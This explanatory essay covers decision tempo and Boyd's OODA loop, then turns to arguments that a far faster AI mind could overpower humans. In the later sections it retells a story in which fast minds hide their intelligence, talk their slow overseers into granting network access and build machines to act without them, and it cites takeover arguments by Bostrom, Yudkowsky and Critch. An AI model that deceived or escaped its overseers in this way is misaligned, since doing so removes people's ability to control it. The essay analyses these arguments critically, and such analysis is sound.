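# Decision tempo, the OODA loop and adversaries that think much faster than humans

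## The speed argument and the terms it needs

Decision tempo is how fast one side in a conflict changes the situation its opponent faces, relative to how fast the opponent can respond. The idea comes from military theory, especially that of John Boyd (1927–1997), an American fighter pilot who held that a side that reads events and acts on them faster can confuse its enemy until the enemy no longer fights as an organised force. Writers on artificial intelligence have since applied the idea to machines. Computers already do some things millions of times faster than people. These writers argue that if a machine could do all of a general's or a hacker's thinking at anything like that rate, people would stand little chance against it.

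Laid out in steps, the argument is a chain of four links:

1. A faster mind has a shorter loop time, which is the whole time from an event to the effect of the response.
2. A shorter loop time gives a higher tempo.
3. A higher tempo confuses the opponent and in the end paralyses its command.
4. An opponent with a paralysed command loses.

Each of these four steps is plausible, but any one can fail while the other three hold. A commander who thinks quickly may have a slow army. An army that reacts quickly may still change nothing its enemy cares about. An enemy facing a rapid series of moves may keep holding a fortified line on orders it received a month ago. A headquarters that loses control on Monday may regain it by Wednesday if nobody exploits the disruption in the meantime. Proof that a machine decides in microseconds therefore supports only the first step, and the others need separate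 evidence.

### Where the time goes

In Boyd's model of action in conflict, the OODA loop, a combatant observes, orients, decides and acts. *Being Faster*, a chapter of the U.S. Marine Corps' manual on tactics, describes a combatant who looks at himself, his surroundings and his enemy, forms a mental picture of the situation, chooses a course of action that his subordinates can carry out, and acts. The action changes the situation, so he has to look again. Boyd's own diagram is more complicated. Observation and orientation never stop in it, and feedback runs among all the parts, as the Canadian officer Luft explains in *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (2023). Orientation, in which the combatant forms his picture from observation, experience and habit, mattered most to Boyd. According to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, Boyd was talking about "operating inside the OODA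 loop" by the mid-1970s but did not sketch the loop until the early 1990s.

For measuring speed, it helps to set the four verbs aside and ask where the clock time goes:

*loop time = sensing + thinking + coordinating + moving + taking effect*

Sensing is the time before anyone notices the event. Thinking covers orientation and decision. Coordinating means making sure everyone who must act knows their part and is ready, and moving means getting people and things where they are needed. Taking effect is the time the action needs once it has begun, as when a blockade has to last for months before a city runs short of food. The formula is a simplification because the steps overlap (a driver can start the engine before anyone has settled the route), which makes the true total less than the sum.

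A mind's speed-up factor is how many times faster than a human it does the same thinking. In the formula, this factor divides only the thinking term. If another term is large, it is the bottleneck, the slow step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become.

A fire brigade is a good everyday example because its response times are measured. *Detailed analysis of fires and response times to fires* (2026), from MHCLG, the ministry responsible for the fire service in England, reports an average response time of 9 minutes 25 seconds for primary fires (serious fires, or ones that threaten life or property) in the year to March 2026. Control-room staff took 1 minute 26 seconds to handle the call and alert a station, the crew took 1 minute 33 seconds to leave, and the drive took 6 minutes 25 seconds, or 68% of the total.

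If the control room had a mind so fast that handling a call took no time, ignoring the time the caller needs to speak, the engine would arrive after 7 minutes 59 seconds instead of 9 minutes 25. Those 86 seconds may matter a great deal in a burning house, but the response speeds up far less than the mind does. The drive also dominated the ten-year trend. Between the years ending March 2016 and March 2026, call handling became one second faster and crews set out eight seconds sooner, but the drive grew by 53 seconds, so the whole response slowed by three quarters of a minute.

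The ministry's response time also leaves out both ends of the loop. It runs from when the control room receives the call to when the first vehicle arrives. It excludes the time before the call, such as half an hour in which a cigarette smoulders in a sofa, and the time it takes to put the fire out. MHCLG warns that response times have no straightforward relationship with the outcome of a fire, partly because the outcome depends so much on how long the fire burned before anyone discovered it.

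Thinking still matters to a fire brigade, because better thinking can shorten steps that are not themselves thinking. Crews take 12 minutes 10 seconds on average to reach a serious outdoor fire and 8 minutes 15 seconds to reach a burning home. The ministry suggests that one reason for the difference may be that a place with no street address is hard to describe and then to find, so poor information can lengthen the drive. A good planner can shorten it by putting the fire station in the right place years before the fire. People disagree about how far this goes when the planner is a machine.

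### Three things that people call speed

Latency is the delay between a signal and the response to it. A smoke alarm has a short latency because it goes off within moments of smoke reaching it, but in England help takes more than nine minutes to arrive. Many claims about fast machines are about latency on one decision. Even if they are true, we can't infer from them how soon anything else will happen.

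Parallel speed is the ability to make many decisions at once. A control room with forty operators can take forty calls at the same time, and on a busy night this matters more than how fast each operator talks. But forty operators cannot handle a single call in a fortieth of the time, because the steps depend on one another. Someone has to learn where the fire is before anyone can send a fire engine. Serial speed is how quickly a person or system can get through a series of steps when each step needs the result of the one before.

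Speed can also mean completing the whole cycle quickly, and the argument about tempo depends on this sense. The contestant who finishes a loop sooner sees the result sooner and can start the next loop from it. According to the U.S. Marine Corps, this advantage accumulates. While the enemy is still making sense of the first move, the faster side is working on its second, and by the fourth or fifth the enemy is responding to situations that no longer exist.

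The length of the cycle includes much more than planning time. The same Marine Corps chapter treats a battalion staff that plans for a day as slower than one that plans for an hour, but it also counts as slow a tank battalion that takes three hours to refuel when another takes two, and a company that stops to eat on the hill it has just captured. A repair team that needs two days to mend a vehicle makes its side slower than a team that does the job overnight. Of these activities, a faster mind directly speeds up only the planning.

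A side can also raise its tempo by working in parallel. A side that does a thousand things at once, none of them quickly, may still overwhelm an opponent who can attend to only ten. The distinction between parallel work and fast thinking matters because the remedies differ. More staff or machines will help a defender who faces too many attacks, but they may not help one who responds too late each time.

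A fast mind can also use its speed to think for longer and still act at the same moment as a slow one. Subjective time is the amount of thinking a fast mind does in a given period, measured by how long a human would need to do it. With a speed-up factor of 1,000, a dispatcher would have about four days of subjective time during the fire engine's six-minute drive. The engine would arrive no sooner. The crew's instructions might be much better, although there may be a limit to how much anyone can work out about a kitchen fire. Speed superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a system that can do what a human mind does but much faster, could both act sooner and think for longer, and arguments about it often confuse these two benefits.

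### Tempo, paralysis and friction

Luft quotes NATO's definition of tempo as "the rate of military action relative to the enemy." British troops in the Falklands in 1982 moved slowly, over difficult ground and in foul weather, with much of their equipment on their backs. But the U.S. Marine Corps credits them with the advantage in speed, because the Argentine forces hardly moved once they had taken up their positions. Since tempo is relative, a side can gain it just as well by slowing its opponent down as by hurrying, an option that discussions of very fast machines tend to neglect.

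The U.S. Marine Corps' basic statement of doctrine, *Warfighting* (1997), defines tempo as speed over time, the *consistent* ability to operate quickly. No force can keep that up forever, because people need sleep and engines need fuel. A side that sprints and then halts may lose the initiative during the halt. Timing also matters, since a defender who counterattacks too early only pushes the enemy back, when waiting a little longer might have let him cut the enemy off.

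Acting faster can also be counterproductive. General Patton distinguished speed from haste, which he defined as sending troops in without proper reconnaissance or supporting fire. Such an attack starts early but finishes very late, so hurrying one step lengthens the whole loop. Luft similarly argues that if a commander misunderstands the situation, processing information faster may only lead to the wrong action sooner. In *Agility wins* (2010), an article for the operations research society INFORMS, Douglas Samuelson says the slogan that the shorter loop always wins oversimplifies Boyd, who knew that making bad decisions quickly is no advantage.

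Command paralysis is the state in which a command still has forces but can no longer give orders that fit the situation. The faster side hopes to cause it because doing so could take less fighting than destroying those forces. A U.S. Marine Corps manual describes an enemy whose units may remain untouched but cannot function together. The manual defines shock as a total but temporary inability to react, and says surprise depends at least as much on what the victim expected and prepared for as on what the attacker does. An attack also tends to weaken as it advances, because it uses up lives and fuel. The attacker therefore has to turn the opponent's confusion into a permanent gain before it wears off, and that takes troops, vehicles and supplies, which move much more slowly than the attacker can think.

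Two older terms describe why real loops run longer than planned ones. The Prussian officer Clausewitz, in *On War*, used "friction" for the mass of small difficulties that make simple things hard in war: rain falls, and a battalion that expected to march for three hours marches for eight. The "fog of war" is the uncertainty in which commanders have to act, knowing only part of what they need to know and believing some things that are false. Officers usually credit Clausewitz with that phrase as well, though the historian Kiesling treats it as a case of readers finding in *On War* what they assume is there. (In his chapter on friction, the fog is weather.)

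Friction slows both sides. Watts (1996), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, argued that whether technology shifts the balance of friction between opponents matters more than whether it reduces one side's total, and he suggested decision-cycle time as one possible measure. A very fast mind might suffer little from confusion at headquarters but still be held up as much as anyone by a washed-out road.

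### Four positions, and where they part

Boyd and the officers who took up his work hold that a faster cycle breaks the opponent. They have in mind human opponents with a modest gap in speed between them. Bostrom and others who write about superintelligence consider a gap of thousands or millions of times, and conclude that the faster mind would win. Sceptics reply that thinking is rarely the slow part, since ships still need time to cross oceans and experiments need time to run, whoever is in charge. Others accept that machines will be fast but worry about the risk to the side that owns them. They argue that a force that relies on machine speed, meaning action too quick for a human to review each step, may escalate a crisis by accident or repeat a mistake ten thousand times before anyone checks. Several of these views are compatible. A person might think that tempo beat armies in the past,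 that a mind a million times faster would gain little more from it, and that handing the decisions to machines is reckless anyway.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. One question is how much of the loop time is spent thinking, which may differ between an armoured campaign and a break-in to a computer network, where almost nothing has to physically move. Others are whether the slower side must respond to each move as it comes or can settle its responses in advance, how much a plan improves with another thousand hours of thought, and whether people can impose delays that a faster opponent cannot avoid by thinking.

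Who controls the slow steps may matter more than how slow they are. A machine might plan a campaign in a second but still need people to drive the trucks, supply the fuel and sign the order. Each of those people has time to think and can refuse. If the machine has its own trucks, or the fight takes place entirely inside computers, no one has the chance to refuse.

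## Boyd's case that a faster cycle breaks the opponent

John Boyd published almost nothing. He spread his theory through more than 1,500 briefings, using a set of slides that grew to 193 pages. The slides leave out most of his explanation, so the best evidence of what he meant is recordings of him talking. Brown and Osinga (2025) transcribed several of these in *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals*, including a 1989 version of his main briefing, "Patterns of Conflict", that he gave to a small class of officers at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia.

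### Fast transients

Boyd told the class that he had started from a puzzle about two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and the YF-17, which the U.S. Air Force was testing in the early 1970s. Several groups had written computer simulations to predict which would do better in a dogfight. Boyd ran all of them and made each group name the better aircraft before anyone saw the flight data. The groups got some things right and others wrong, and they couldn't explain their mistakes.

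The simulations had not captured the value of giving up energy. An aircraft's energy combines its height and speed, and the accepted advice was to gain energy or at least conserve it, but the test pilots sometimes did the opposite. A pilot with an enemy behind him can give up speed in a hard turn, let the pursuer overshoot, and then regain speed to attack. Boyd called these abrupt changes "fast transients". They have to be short because a real air battle involves many aircraft, and a pilot who keeps circling with one opponent becomes an easy target for another.

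Boyd illustrated the point with two jets from the Korean War, the American F-86 and the Soviet-built MiG-15. The MiG climbed and accelerated faster and held a tighter sustained turn, so by the usual measures it was the more manoeuvrable aircraft. But the F-86 had a bubble canopy that gave its pilot a much better view, and fully powered hydraulic controls that let him switch from one turn to another while the MiG pilot was still straining to move his stick. Boyd said the MiG could win if the F-86 stayed in a single turn, but if the F-86 kept reversing direction, the MiG lagged a little more with each reversal until it ended up in front of the F-86's guns.

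In Boyd's account, the American pilot saw more through the canopy, understood it better because of his training, and flew an aircraft that responded sooner. His advantage was mostly in sensing and moving, and he didn't need to think faster than his opponent.

Boyd then suggested that quick changes of state might win wars as well as dogfights, and he looked for the same pattern in military history from Sun Tzu onwards. The first two cases he gave the class were the Israeli rescue of hostages at Entebbe airport in 1976, which was over before the other side understood what was happening, and the German defeat of France in 1940.

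### From ambiguity to collapse

In Boyd's account, the faster side changes the situation before its opponent has made sense of the last change. The opponent's information is now ambiguous because it fits several explanations. He settles on one and acts, but by then the situation has changed again and no longer matches his picture of it. Boyd called this a mismatch and told the class it was the key word. The situation keeps changing while the opponent corrects his picture, so each correction comes a little later than the one before.

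Boyd used an officer in the front row to show what this does to a person. Suppose your boss gives you a task, he said, then a second when you are about halfway through, and then a third. You can't do them all, he won't let you drop any, and your next posting depends on it. Most people would only be miserable. When their lives are at stake, Boyd said, they start to break down, and he wanted to produce this condition in an enemy commander.

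*The Essence of Strategy* (Richards, 2017), a set of slides that reproduces many of Boyd's, reduces the sequence to a short diagram. Operating inside the opponent's loop leads to ambiguity, and ambiguity leads to panic, confusion and disorder. Richards added "plus menace" beside the second step. This condition matters because someone who doesn't know what his enemy is doing can wait until things become clearer if the enemy can't hurt him soon.

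The last step in Boyd's argument, from confused people to a collapsed army, depends on the links between the army's parts. Boyd thought of an opponent as an organism with several centres of gravity, and *Colonel John Boyds Thoughts on Disruption* explains that he often looked for the decisive weak points in the links between them. His slides recommend creating many "non-cooperative" centres of gravity inside the enemy. An artillery regiment and an armoured division may each be in good order, but they can't fight as one force if neither knows what the other is doing, whether because a telephone line has been cut or because they don't trust each other.

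In Boyd's favourite cases, many things besides speed helped break the opponent. When Genghis Khan invaded the Khwarazmian state in Central Asia in 1219, his outnumbered columns advanced hundreds of miles apart, and Boyd asked why nobody had defeated them one at a time. He answered that the Mongols had better leadership, intelligence, communications and mobility, and that they spread propaganda and terror ahead of them, so that they seemed to be everywhere. They may well have operated inside their opponent's loop. But a frightened ruler relying mostly on rumour would also make bad decisions against a slow enemy, so we can't tell from this case how much tempo contributed to his defeat.

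Boyd cared about a force's tempo relative to its opponent's, so his advice was not simply to hurry. When an officer asked whether the theory meant that you had to act first, Boyd said no: "I can be slow as long as I slow his down even more." He thought the guerrillas in Vietnam moved very slowly but still had the higher tempo, because the Americans were blundering about and couldn't match even that pace. His slides list rapidity as only one of four qualities that a force needs, along with variety, harmony (the parts of the force acting together) and initiative.

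### Why orientation comes first

Most of the detail in Boyd's finished diagram of the OODA loop concerns orientation. In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, he divided orientation into five connected parts: genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experiences, new information, and "analyses/synthesis", which means pulling existing ideas apart and combining the pieces into a new picture. He labelled a decision a hypothesis and an action a test of it.

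Boyd told an audience to think of the parlour game in which twenty people pass a message round a circle. The message comes back different, though nobody is trying to distort it, because each person stresses some parts and plays down others. Two commanders who read the same report also stress different parts of it.

Two arrows in the diagram run directly from orientation to observation and to action, and Boyd labelled both "implicit guidance and control". The arrow to observation means that what people already believe affects where they look. The arrow to action bypasses the decision, and Armed Forces Journal's *Perspectives looped back in* compares this to a reflex. Boyd used the German word *Fingerspitzengefühl*, "fingertip feeling", for this skill in a commander, and thought the ice-hockey player Wayne Gretzky had it too. He said the skill was partly natural but also took a great deal of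 training and experience.

For a whole unit to act this way, its members need similar orientations, which they get by working together for a long time. They also need to know what their commander wants. Boyd described the German idea of a mission as a contract. The superior says what he wants done and leaves the subordinate wide freedom over how to do it, and the subordinate may object beforehand if he thinks the task impossible or the resources too small. A shared main effort, the *Schwerpunkt*, keeps the subordinates working toward the same goal. A captain who finds an undefended bridge can cross it without asking, because he knows the purpose of the whole operation is to cross the river.

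This saves thinking time in the moment and probably even more coordinating time. But it complicates the idea that the faster thinker wins, because a well-trained force did much of its thinking years ago. In familiar situations it may respond about as quickly as an opponent who can reason much faster. It is weaker in unfamiliar situations, where its reflexes are wrong, which is a good reason for Boyd to have listed variety alongside rapidity.

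### A toy model of a stale picture

The simple arithmetic model below illustrates how the mechanism might work. Its numbers are invented, and it isn't based on any army's records.

Suppose the situation changes at random, once every *m* hours on average, and each change makes existing orders useless. Suppose also that by the time an order takes effect, the picture behind it is τ hours old (τ is the Greek letter tau). The order still fits only if nothing changed during those τ hours, and for random changes of this kind the probability of that is:

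*share of orders that still fit = e^(−τ/m)*

where *e* is about 2.718. Take a headquarters whose picture is 12 hours old. If the situation changes once a day on average (*m* = 24), 61% of its orders still fit. If the attacker can change it every six hours (*m* = 6), only 14% do. The headquarters hasn't become any slower or stupider, but most of what it orders is now wrong.

The attacker's speed of thought matters only through *m*, which depends on how fast the attacker can change the situation. If the attacker already makes important moves as often as its tanks and fuel allow, say every six hours, planning a thousand times faster leaves *m* at six, and the defender's orders go stale no sooner than before. If slow planning had been holding the tanks back, faster planning will lower *m*, but only to what the tanks and fuel allow.

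The defender can shorten τ or give orders that survive most changes. A captain on the spot whose information is one hour old gives orders that fit 85% of the time even when *m* is six, which is the arithmetical case for letting him cross the bridge without asking. An order such as "Hold this town" stays sensible through events that would ruin a detailed timetable. Only changes that spoil the order count, so its *m* is much larger.

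The model can also account for deception. The formula assumes that the picture was right when it was fresh. If the enemy's tricks make it wrong half the time from the start, the 61% drops to 30% without any increase in tempo. But the model leaves out panic. A headquarters where only 14% of orders still fit the situation is in serious trouble, but the formula doesn't show that its officers lose their nerve, which Boyd's theory requires.

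### Rival cycles as equations

Researchers in Australia have taken a more ambitious mathematical approach. Kalloniatis and Zuparic (2015), in *Fixed points and stability in the two-network frustrated Kuramoto model*, adapted a standard model in which many oscillators pull one another into step. Picture each member of two rival organisations, Blue and Red, as a hand moving round a clock face, where one circuit is one cycle of perceiving, deciding and acting. A member of Blue, at position βᵢ, moves according to:

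*dβᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + σ Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ sin(βⱼ − βᵢ) + ζ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ sin(ρⱼ + φ − βᵢ)*

The left side is how fast he moves round the clock, and ωᵢ is the speed he would keep if left alone. The middle term pulls him into step with colleagues, with strength σ; Bᵢⱼ is 1 if he has a link to colleague *j* and 0 if he doesn't. The last term pulls him, with strength ζ, towards a position φ ahead of the Red members he faces. Mᵢⱼ specifies who faces whom, and ρⱼ is Red member *j*'s position. Red's equation has the same form.

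In the main example, each side had 21 members. Blue was a hierarchy and Red a random network, with sixteen pairs of opposing members in contact. Red's members were slightly faster on average, and without this contact Red would have lapped Blue. But Blue took the lead because it aimed to be ahead, while Red aimed only to keep level.

Blue's actual lead grew as it aimed further ahead, peaking at about a sixth of a cycle when it aimed for about two fifths. Once it aimed for nearly half a cycle, the two sides' cycles no longer stayed locked together, and Blue periodically slipped behind.

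A second experiment is more interesting for Boyd's theory because one side fell apart. Kalloniatis and Zuparic had both sides aim equally far ahead, gave Blue's members a much stronger pull on one another than Red's had, and gradually increased the strength of the contact between the sides. The Red members in contact with Blue moved in step with Blue, while the rest of Red drifted out of step with them and eventually lost all coherence. Red broke up even as Blue's lead shrank towards zero. In this case, the outcome depended on how strongly each organisation held together, which agrees with Boyd's remarks about harmony better than with the slogan about the shorter loop.

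Later papers explicitly link the same mathematics to the OODA loop. *Adversarial decision strategies in multiple network phased oscillators* (2020) adds a third population, Green, and finds that a side that tries to be too far ahead of its rival may let the third party get ahead. *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling* (2023) connects the cycles to equations for combat losses, so that decisions and casualties can affect each other.

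These models can be used to explore the consequences of being ahead, but they are poor evidence that being ahead wins. *Mathematical modelling of decision cycles in a competitive environment with neutral parties* (2022) makes a population more effective when its cycle is ahead by up to half a turn, so the advantage is an assumption. Kalloniatis and Zuparic likewise chose a sine function so that repeatedly lapping an opponent would bring no benefit. That may be reasonable for two human staffs, but it means their model can't be used to test whether a mind that completes a million cycles to its opponent's one would gain anything from the extra laps.

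### What the critics get right

The Korean example is weaker than it once seemed. During and after the war, Americans commonly claimed that F-86 pilots had shot down about ten MiGs for every F-86 they lost. Later research cut the figure sharply, and a 2008 RAND Corporation study put it at 1.8 to one overall and perhaps 1.3 to one against Soviet pilots. If the later figures are right, the F-86's quick controls can't have given it the overwhelming advantage once claimed. The smaller margin against Soviet pilots, who were generally better trained than the Chinese and North Koreans, also suggests that much of the difference came from the pilots.

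How much this weakens Boyd's case depends partly on where he got the idea. *Boyd, Aerial Combat and the OODA Loop* (Beakley) repeats the familiar story that Boyd devised the loop to explain the kills over Korea. *Opportunity Lost* (Brown, 2021) reproduces a note in Boyd's handwriting that contradicts this story and credits the YF-16 and YF-17 tests. I think Brown's evidence settles where the idea came from.

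 It doesn't rescue the example, though, since a theory needs good cases wherever it came from.

Jim Storr, a British officer, challenged the loop itself in *The Human Face of War*. He argued that a division apparently needs 24 hours to carry out an operation and at least 12 to plan one, so a true divisional loop would last at least 36 hours. Yet divisions in the 1991 Gulf War reacted far faster. In his view, armies observe, orient and act continuously rather than in sequence, and make decisions only occasionally, so there is no loop to get inside.

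Boyd's defenders can answer, as Armed Forces Journal does, that Storr refuted the simple circle and not Boyd's diagram, where the stages overlap. This is a fair reply, but if everything overlaps, a loop no longer has a definite length, and no one can measure whose loop is shorter. The claim is easier to defend if it is about delay. Even a headquarters that observes continuously bases each order on a picture formed some time earlier, and the enemy can make that picture obsolete.

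*Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled, Command and Control* (2021) raises a related complaint, that the loop leaves out planning and the delays in a system, and so makes speed look like the aim. The psychologist Berndt Brehmer developed a "dynamic" OODA loop to fix this.

Stephen Robinson's *The Blind Strategist* (2021) challenges Boyd's history, arguing that he relied on the self-serving memoirs of German generals and on the British writer Basil Liddell Hart, who later tried to claim credit for the blitzkrieg. In 1979 and 1980 Boyd and his associates questioned two of those generals, Hermann Balck and Friedrich von Mellenthin, whose answers contradicted many of the group's ideas. According to Robinson, Boyd ignored the answers and misrepresented the evidence.

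Brown, a Marine officer who has written his own book about Boyd, replied that Robinson had judged Boyd's response to those meetings mainly by a 1978 version of the briefing, which predated them. The archive holds 33 sets of slides for "Patterns of Conflict", several of them from after the meetings, and Boyd wrote most of his other work after them too. Boyd told an audience in about 1986 that Liddell Hart's book was "a lot of garbage". In the 1989 lecture he mentioned Liddell Hart six times, Sun Tzu 37 times and Clausewitz 46 times.

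Brown makes a strong case against the charge of deceit. He is less convincing on whether the history was sound, and he concedes that the interviews raise valid questions about a theory that relied on ideas its supposed practitioners rejected. He shows that Boyd kept revising his slides, but not that he revised this part. In 1989 Boyd was still telling officers that the Germans had operated fast and the French couldn't keep up.

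Boyd's slides, which Richards reproduces, list twelve successful blitzkriegs and five failures, and the same numbers for guerrilla campaigns. Among the blitzkriegs, Boyd counted Russia in 1941 as a success and Russia in the winter of 1941–42 as a failure, although they were stages of one invasion. The slides also don't record which side had the higher tempo in each case, so they can't show that tempo decided the outcome.

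Franklin Spinney, a Pentagon analyst who worked with Boyd, offered a correction by distinguishing speed from quickness. Speed is how fast something goes, while quickness is how readily it changes from one thing to another. The MiG was faster, but the F-86 was quicker. An army can travel down a road at forty miles an hour and still need two days to turn round. On this reading, Boyd's theory favours the side that can change its plans and its movements together.

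### Machines in the cockpit

Boyd started with air combat, which is also where people have most directly tested fast machines against human opponents. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest called AlphaDogfight. A program from a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated fights.

The conditions favoured the program. It received exact data on the position of the pilot's aircraft, better than any real sensor would supply, while the pilot had to track his opponent through a virtual-reality headset. It also took head-on gun shots that safety rules forbid human pilots to practise. It fought one opponent at a time with guns only, and Boyd had warned his class not to mistake that kind of duel for an air battle.

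Real flights followed in September 2023, when the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly, flew dogfights against a crewed F-16 over California. The aircraft came within about 2,000 feet of each other at a combined speed of 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout but didn't have to take over during the dogfights. The flights showed that software could fight safely in a real aircraft. The Air Force and DARPA didn't publish who won, so it's unclear whether the software fought better than a person.

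The program also had a slower development cycle. Over 21 flights in less than a year, the X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The program could react in a fraction of a second during a fight, but correcting what it had learned, or its orientation in Boyd's terms, required engineers, test flights and weeks of work.

Even a clear victory for the machine would leave much of Boyd's theory untested, because a program can win by aiming more accurately or reacting a tenth of a second sooner, without ever confusing the pilot. To support the theory, the recordings would have to show the pilot's understanding of the fight growing more and more out of date, and his decisions getting worse as a result.

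In 2025 software from the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing flew a Gripen E fighter in exercises beyond visual range, including one against another real aircraft, and told the pilot when to fire. At those distances a missile can take a minute or more to arrive, so a few milliseconds of reaction time matter much less than in a gunfight, and choosing where to be when the missile arrives matters more.

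## The case that a much faster mind would win

The pilots and generals Boyd wrote about thought at about the same speed as their enemies. Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and other writers on superintelligence consider a much larger difference in speed.

Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation, a computer copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) that Milan (2024) reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*, Bostrom says an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. If a friend dropped a teacup, the 10,000-fold emulation could watch it sink towards the carpet for several hours. (Gravity is a little less generous. A cup falls a metre in about 0.45 seconds,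 which would feel like an hour and a quarter.)

The argument from speed doesn't require the emulation to have better ideas than the person it copies, only much more time to think. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's book, explains that he treats better thinking as a separate kind of superintelligence, and many minds working together as a third.

### The world in slow motion

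In Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), humans are the fast side. On an Earth full of brilliant people, the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit of a message every second. The first picture takes a month and a half to arrive, and researchers use the ten years before the next one to work out the physics of the senders' universe. They conclude that their world is a simulation and that the aliens outside it, who are slow and not very intelligent, are trying to teach them to say "rock".

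The humans hide how clever they are. In about half an hour of alien time, they learn the aliens' psychology and talk them into granting internet access. They break into servers, work out how the aliens' equivalent of proteins folds, and send orders to laboratories. Then they pay one unsuspecting alien to mix vials that arrive in the post. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build better ones, and from then on the humans can act without the aliens' help. This all takes three alien days, or half a billion human years.

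That is a speed-up factor of about 60 billion, thousands of times more than anyone gets from comparing computers with brains. The humans are also much cleverer than the aliens, so their victory doesn't show what speed alone could do. But the story shows how a fast mind might handle a slow world. The humans take very few actions and spend most of the half a billion years waiting. For them, a parcel that spends one day in the alien post takes about 170 million years to arrive.

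Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, uses slow motion to make a more general argument. He found that when he described one way AI might defeat humanity, his listeners thought of a way to prevent it and stopped worrying. So he began by showing them a slow-motion video in which people hardly seem to move. He then asked them to imagine AI systems that decide and act ten million times faster than humans. In a year, such systems would gain ten million years of experience, and people would look to them about as active as plants.

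The comparison lets Critch argue that the machine would be dangerous without guessing its plan. It may also exaggerate the machine's advantage. The machine's own trucks and motors would be in slow motion too, but someone watching the video may imagine walking among the frozen people and rearranging them.

### Where "millions of times faster" comes from

The usual estimate of a machine mind's speed advantage comes from comparing computer parts with brain parts. According to Shortform's summary of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put a neuron's maximum rate at about 200 cycles a second and the speed of nerve signals at about 120 metres a second. A processor running at two billion cycles a second is ten million times faster than that neuron. Electronic signals, which can approach the speed of light, travel around two million times faster than nerve signals.

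A tick of the clock does much less work than a neuron does when it fires, though. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), allow for this in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website. They suppose that reproducing one neural spike takes 1,000 transistor operations, each of which has to wait for the one before:

*speed-up = 1,000,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 100) = 10,000*

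A transistor can switch a billion times a second, while a fast neuron fires 100 times a second. Only operations that must run in sequence slow the machine down. If each neuron also needs hundreds of transistors working in parallel, the machine gets bigger but no slower.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer a 10,000-fold speed-up over human thought as an illustration of what physics permits. They concede that scientists disagree about how many transistors it takes to simulate a neuron "choosing" whether to fire, but they would be surprised if the simulation needed much more than a thousand steps in sequence. If it needed a million, the speed-up would fall to tenfold.

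A chip's clock speed is a very poor guide to how fast existing AI systems think. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives the example of a language model, which writes in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. To produce one token, the chip multiplies large tables of numbers about 200 times in a row. On Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, each multiplication must take at least 100 microseconds for the chip to run efficiently. The 200 together take 20 milliseconds, so the model can write about 50 tokens a second. The chip's clock ticks more than 20 million times for each token.

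Purpose-built hardware might do far better. In the comments on that post, an engineer who works on AI chips suggested giving every connection in a network its own multiplying circuit. He estimated that this could run the network about a million times faster than a brain, although a model the size of GPT-3.5 would need some 310,000 times as much silicon as one of Nvidia's H100 chips. The post's author replied that a single chip on the scale of a brain would cover about two square kilometres. The time light takes to cross that chip would limit its clock to at most 300,000 cycles a second, only about 300 times the rate the engineer had assumed for the brain. The engineer would use many smaller chips instead, but signals would still take time to travel between them.

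Heat is another obstacle. A brain runs on about 20 watts. A machine that used the same energy per thought but had a million times as many thoughts per second would need 20 megawatts, nearly all of which would become heat. Spreading the parts out would make them easier to cool but would also slow the machine down. As Sandberg explains in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, very fast computers have to be small because light travels only about a foot in a nanosecond.

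Sandberg also thinks computing is still very far from its physical limits, so a large speed-up remains possible. But ten million is a poor estimate for a whole humanlike mind, and much of the argument doesn't depend on it. A mind only 100 times faster than a human's would do a year's worth of human thinking in less than four days. A machine might also run a small part of itself very fast for urgent reactions and use the slower whole when it had time.

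### How long a second would feel

To convert clock time into subjective time, multiply it by the speed-up factor:

| Speed-up factor | 0.2 seconds | 1 second | 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 seconds | 1 minute 40 seconds | 100 days |
| 1,000 | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 16 minutes 40 seconds | 2.7 years |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2.8 hours | 27 years |
| 1,000,000 | 2.3 days | 11.6 days | 2,700 years |

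A signal in optical fibre takes at least 0.19 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth and come back. The round trip is 40,000 kilometres, and Sandberg says light in fibre travels at about 70% of its speed in a vacuum, or 210,000 kilometres a second. The signal takes longer if the cable doesn't follow the shortest route. A mind running at a million times human speed would wait more than two subjective days for each reply.

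People wait the same fifth of a second for each reply, so the delay gives them no direct advantage, but it does limit how much the machine gains from thinking faster. Suppose a break-in takes 1,000 exchanges with a computer on the far side of the Earth, and each depends on the previous reply. A person who thinks for ten seconds before each message would need 2 hours 50 minutes. The mind that thinks a million times faster would need 3 minutes 20 seconds, almost all of it waiting, so it would finish only 51 times sooner. A mind a billion times faster would take about as long.

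Three minutes may still be too little time for the defenders to notice anything. The machine could also reduce the delay by running a copy of itself near the target. If each reply took a thousandth of a second, the 1,000 exchanges would take about one second.

Copies on different continents, though, would each have days' worth of new thoughts before getting a reply to a message, so they would often have to act without agreeing first. Boyd wanted to break his enemies into parts that couldn't cooperate, and a very fast mind spread across the world might struggle to avoid breaking up this way even without being attacked.

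Very fast minds would also have little new to look at. A camera that takes 60 pictures a second would give the million-fold mind a new one every 4.6 subjective hours. Sandberg explains that a faster camera would help only up to a point, because it collects less light for each picture, which makes the image noisier.

### What the extra time would buy

A fast mind could work out its answers before its opponent moves. If the opponent has ten plausible moves at each turn, looking three turns ahead means considering 1,000 sequences. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a human could give each sequence a full day's thought in 24 hours.

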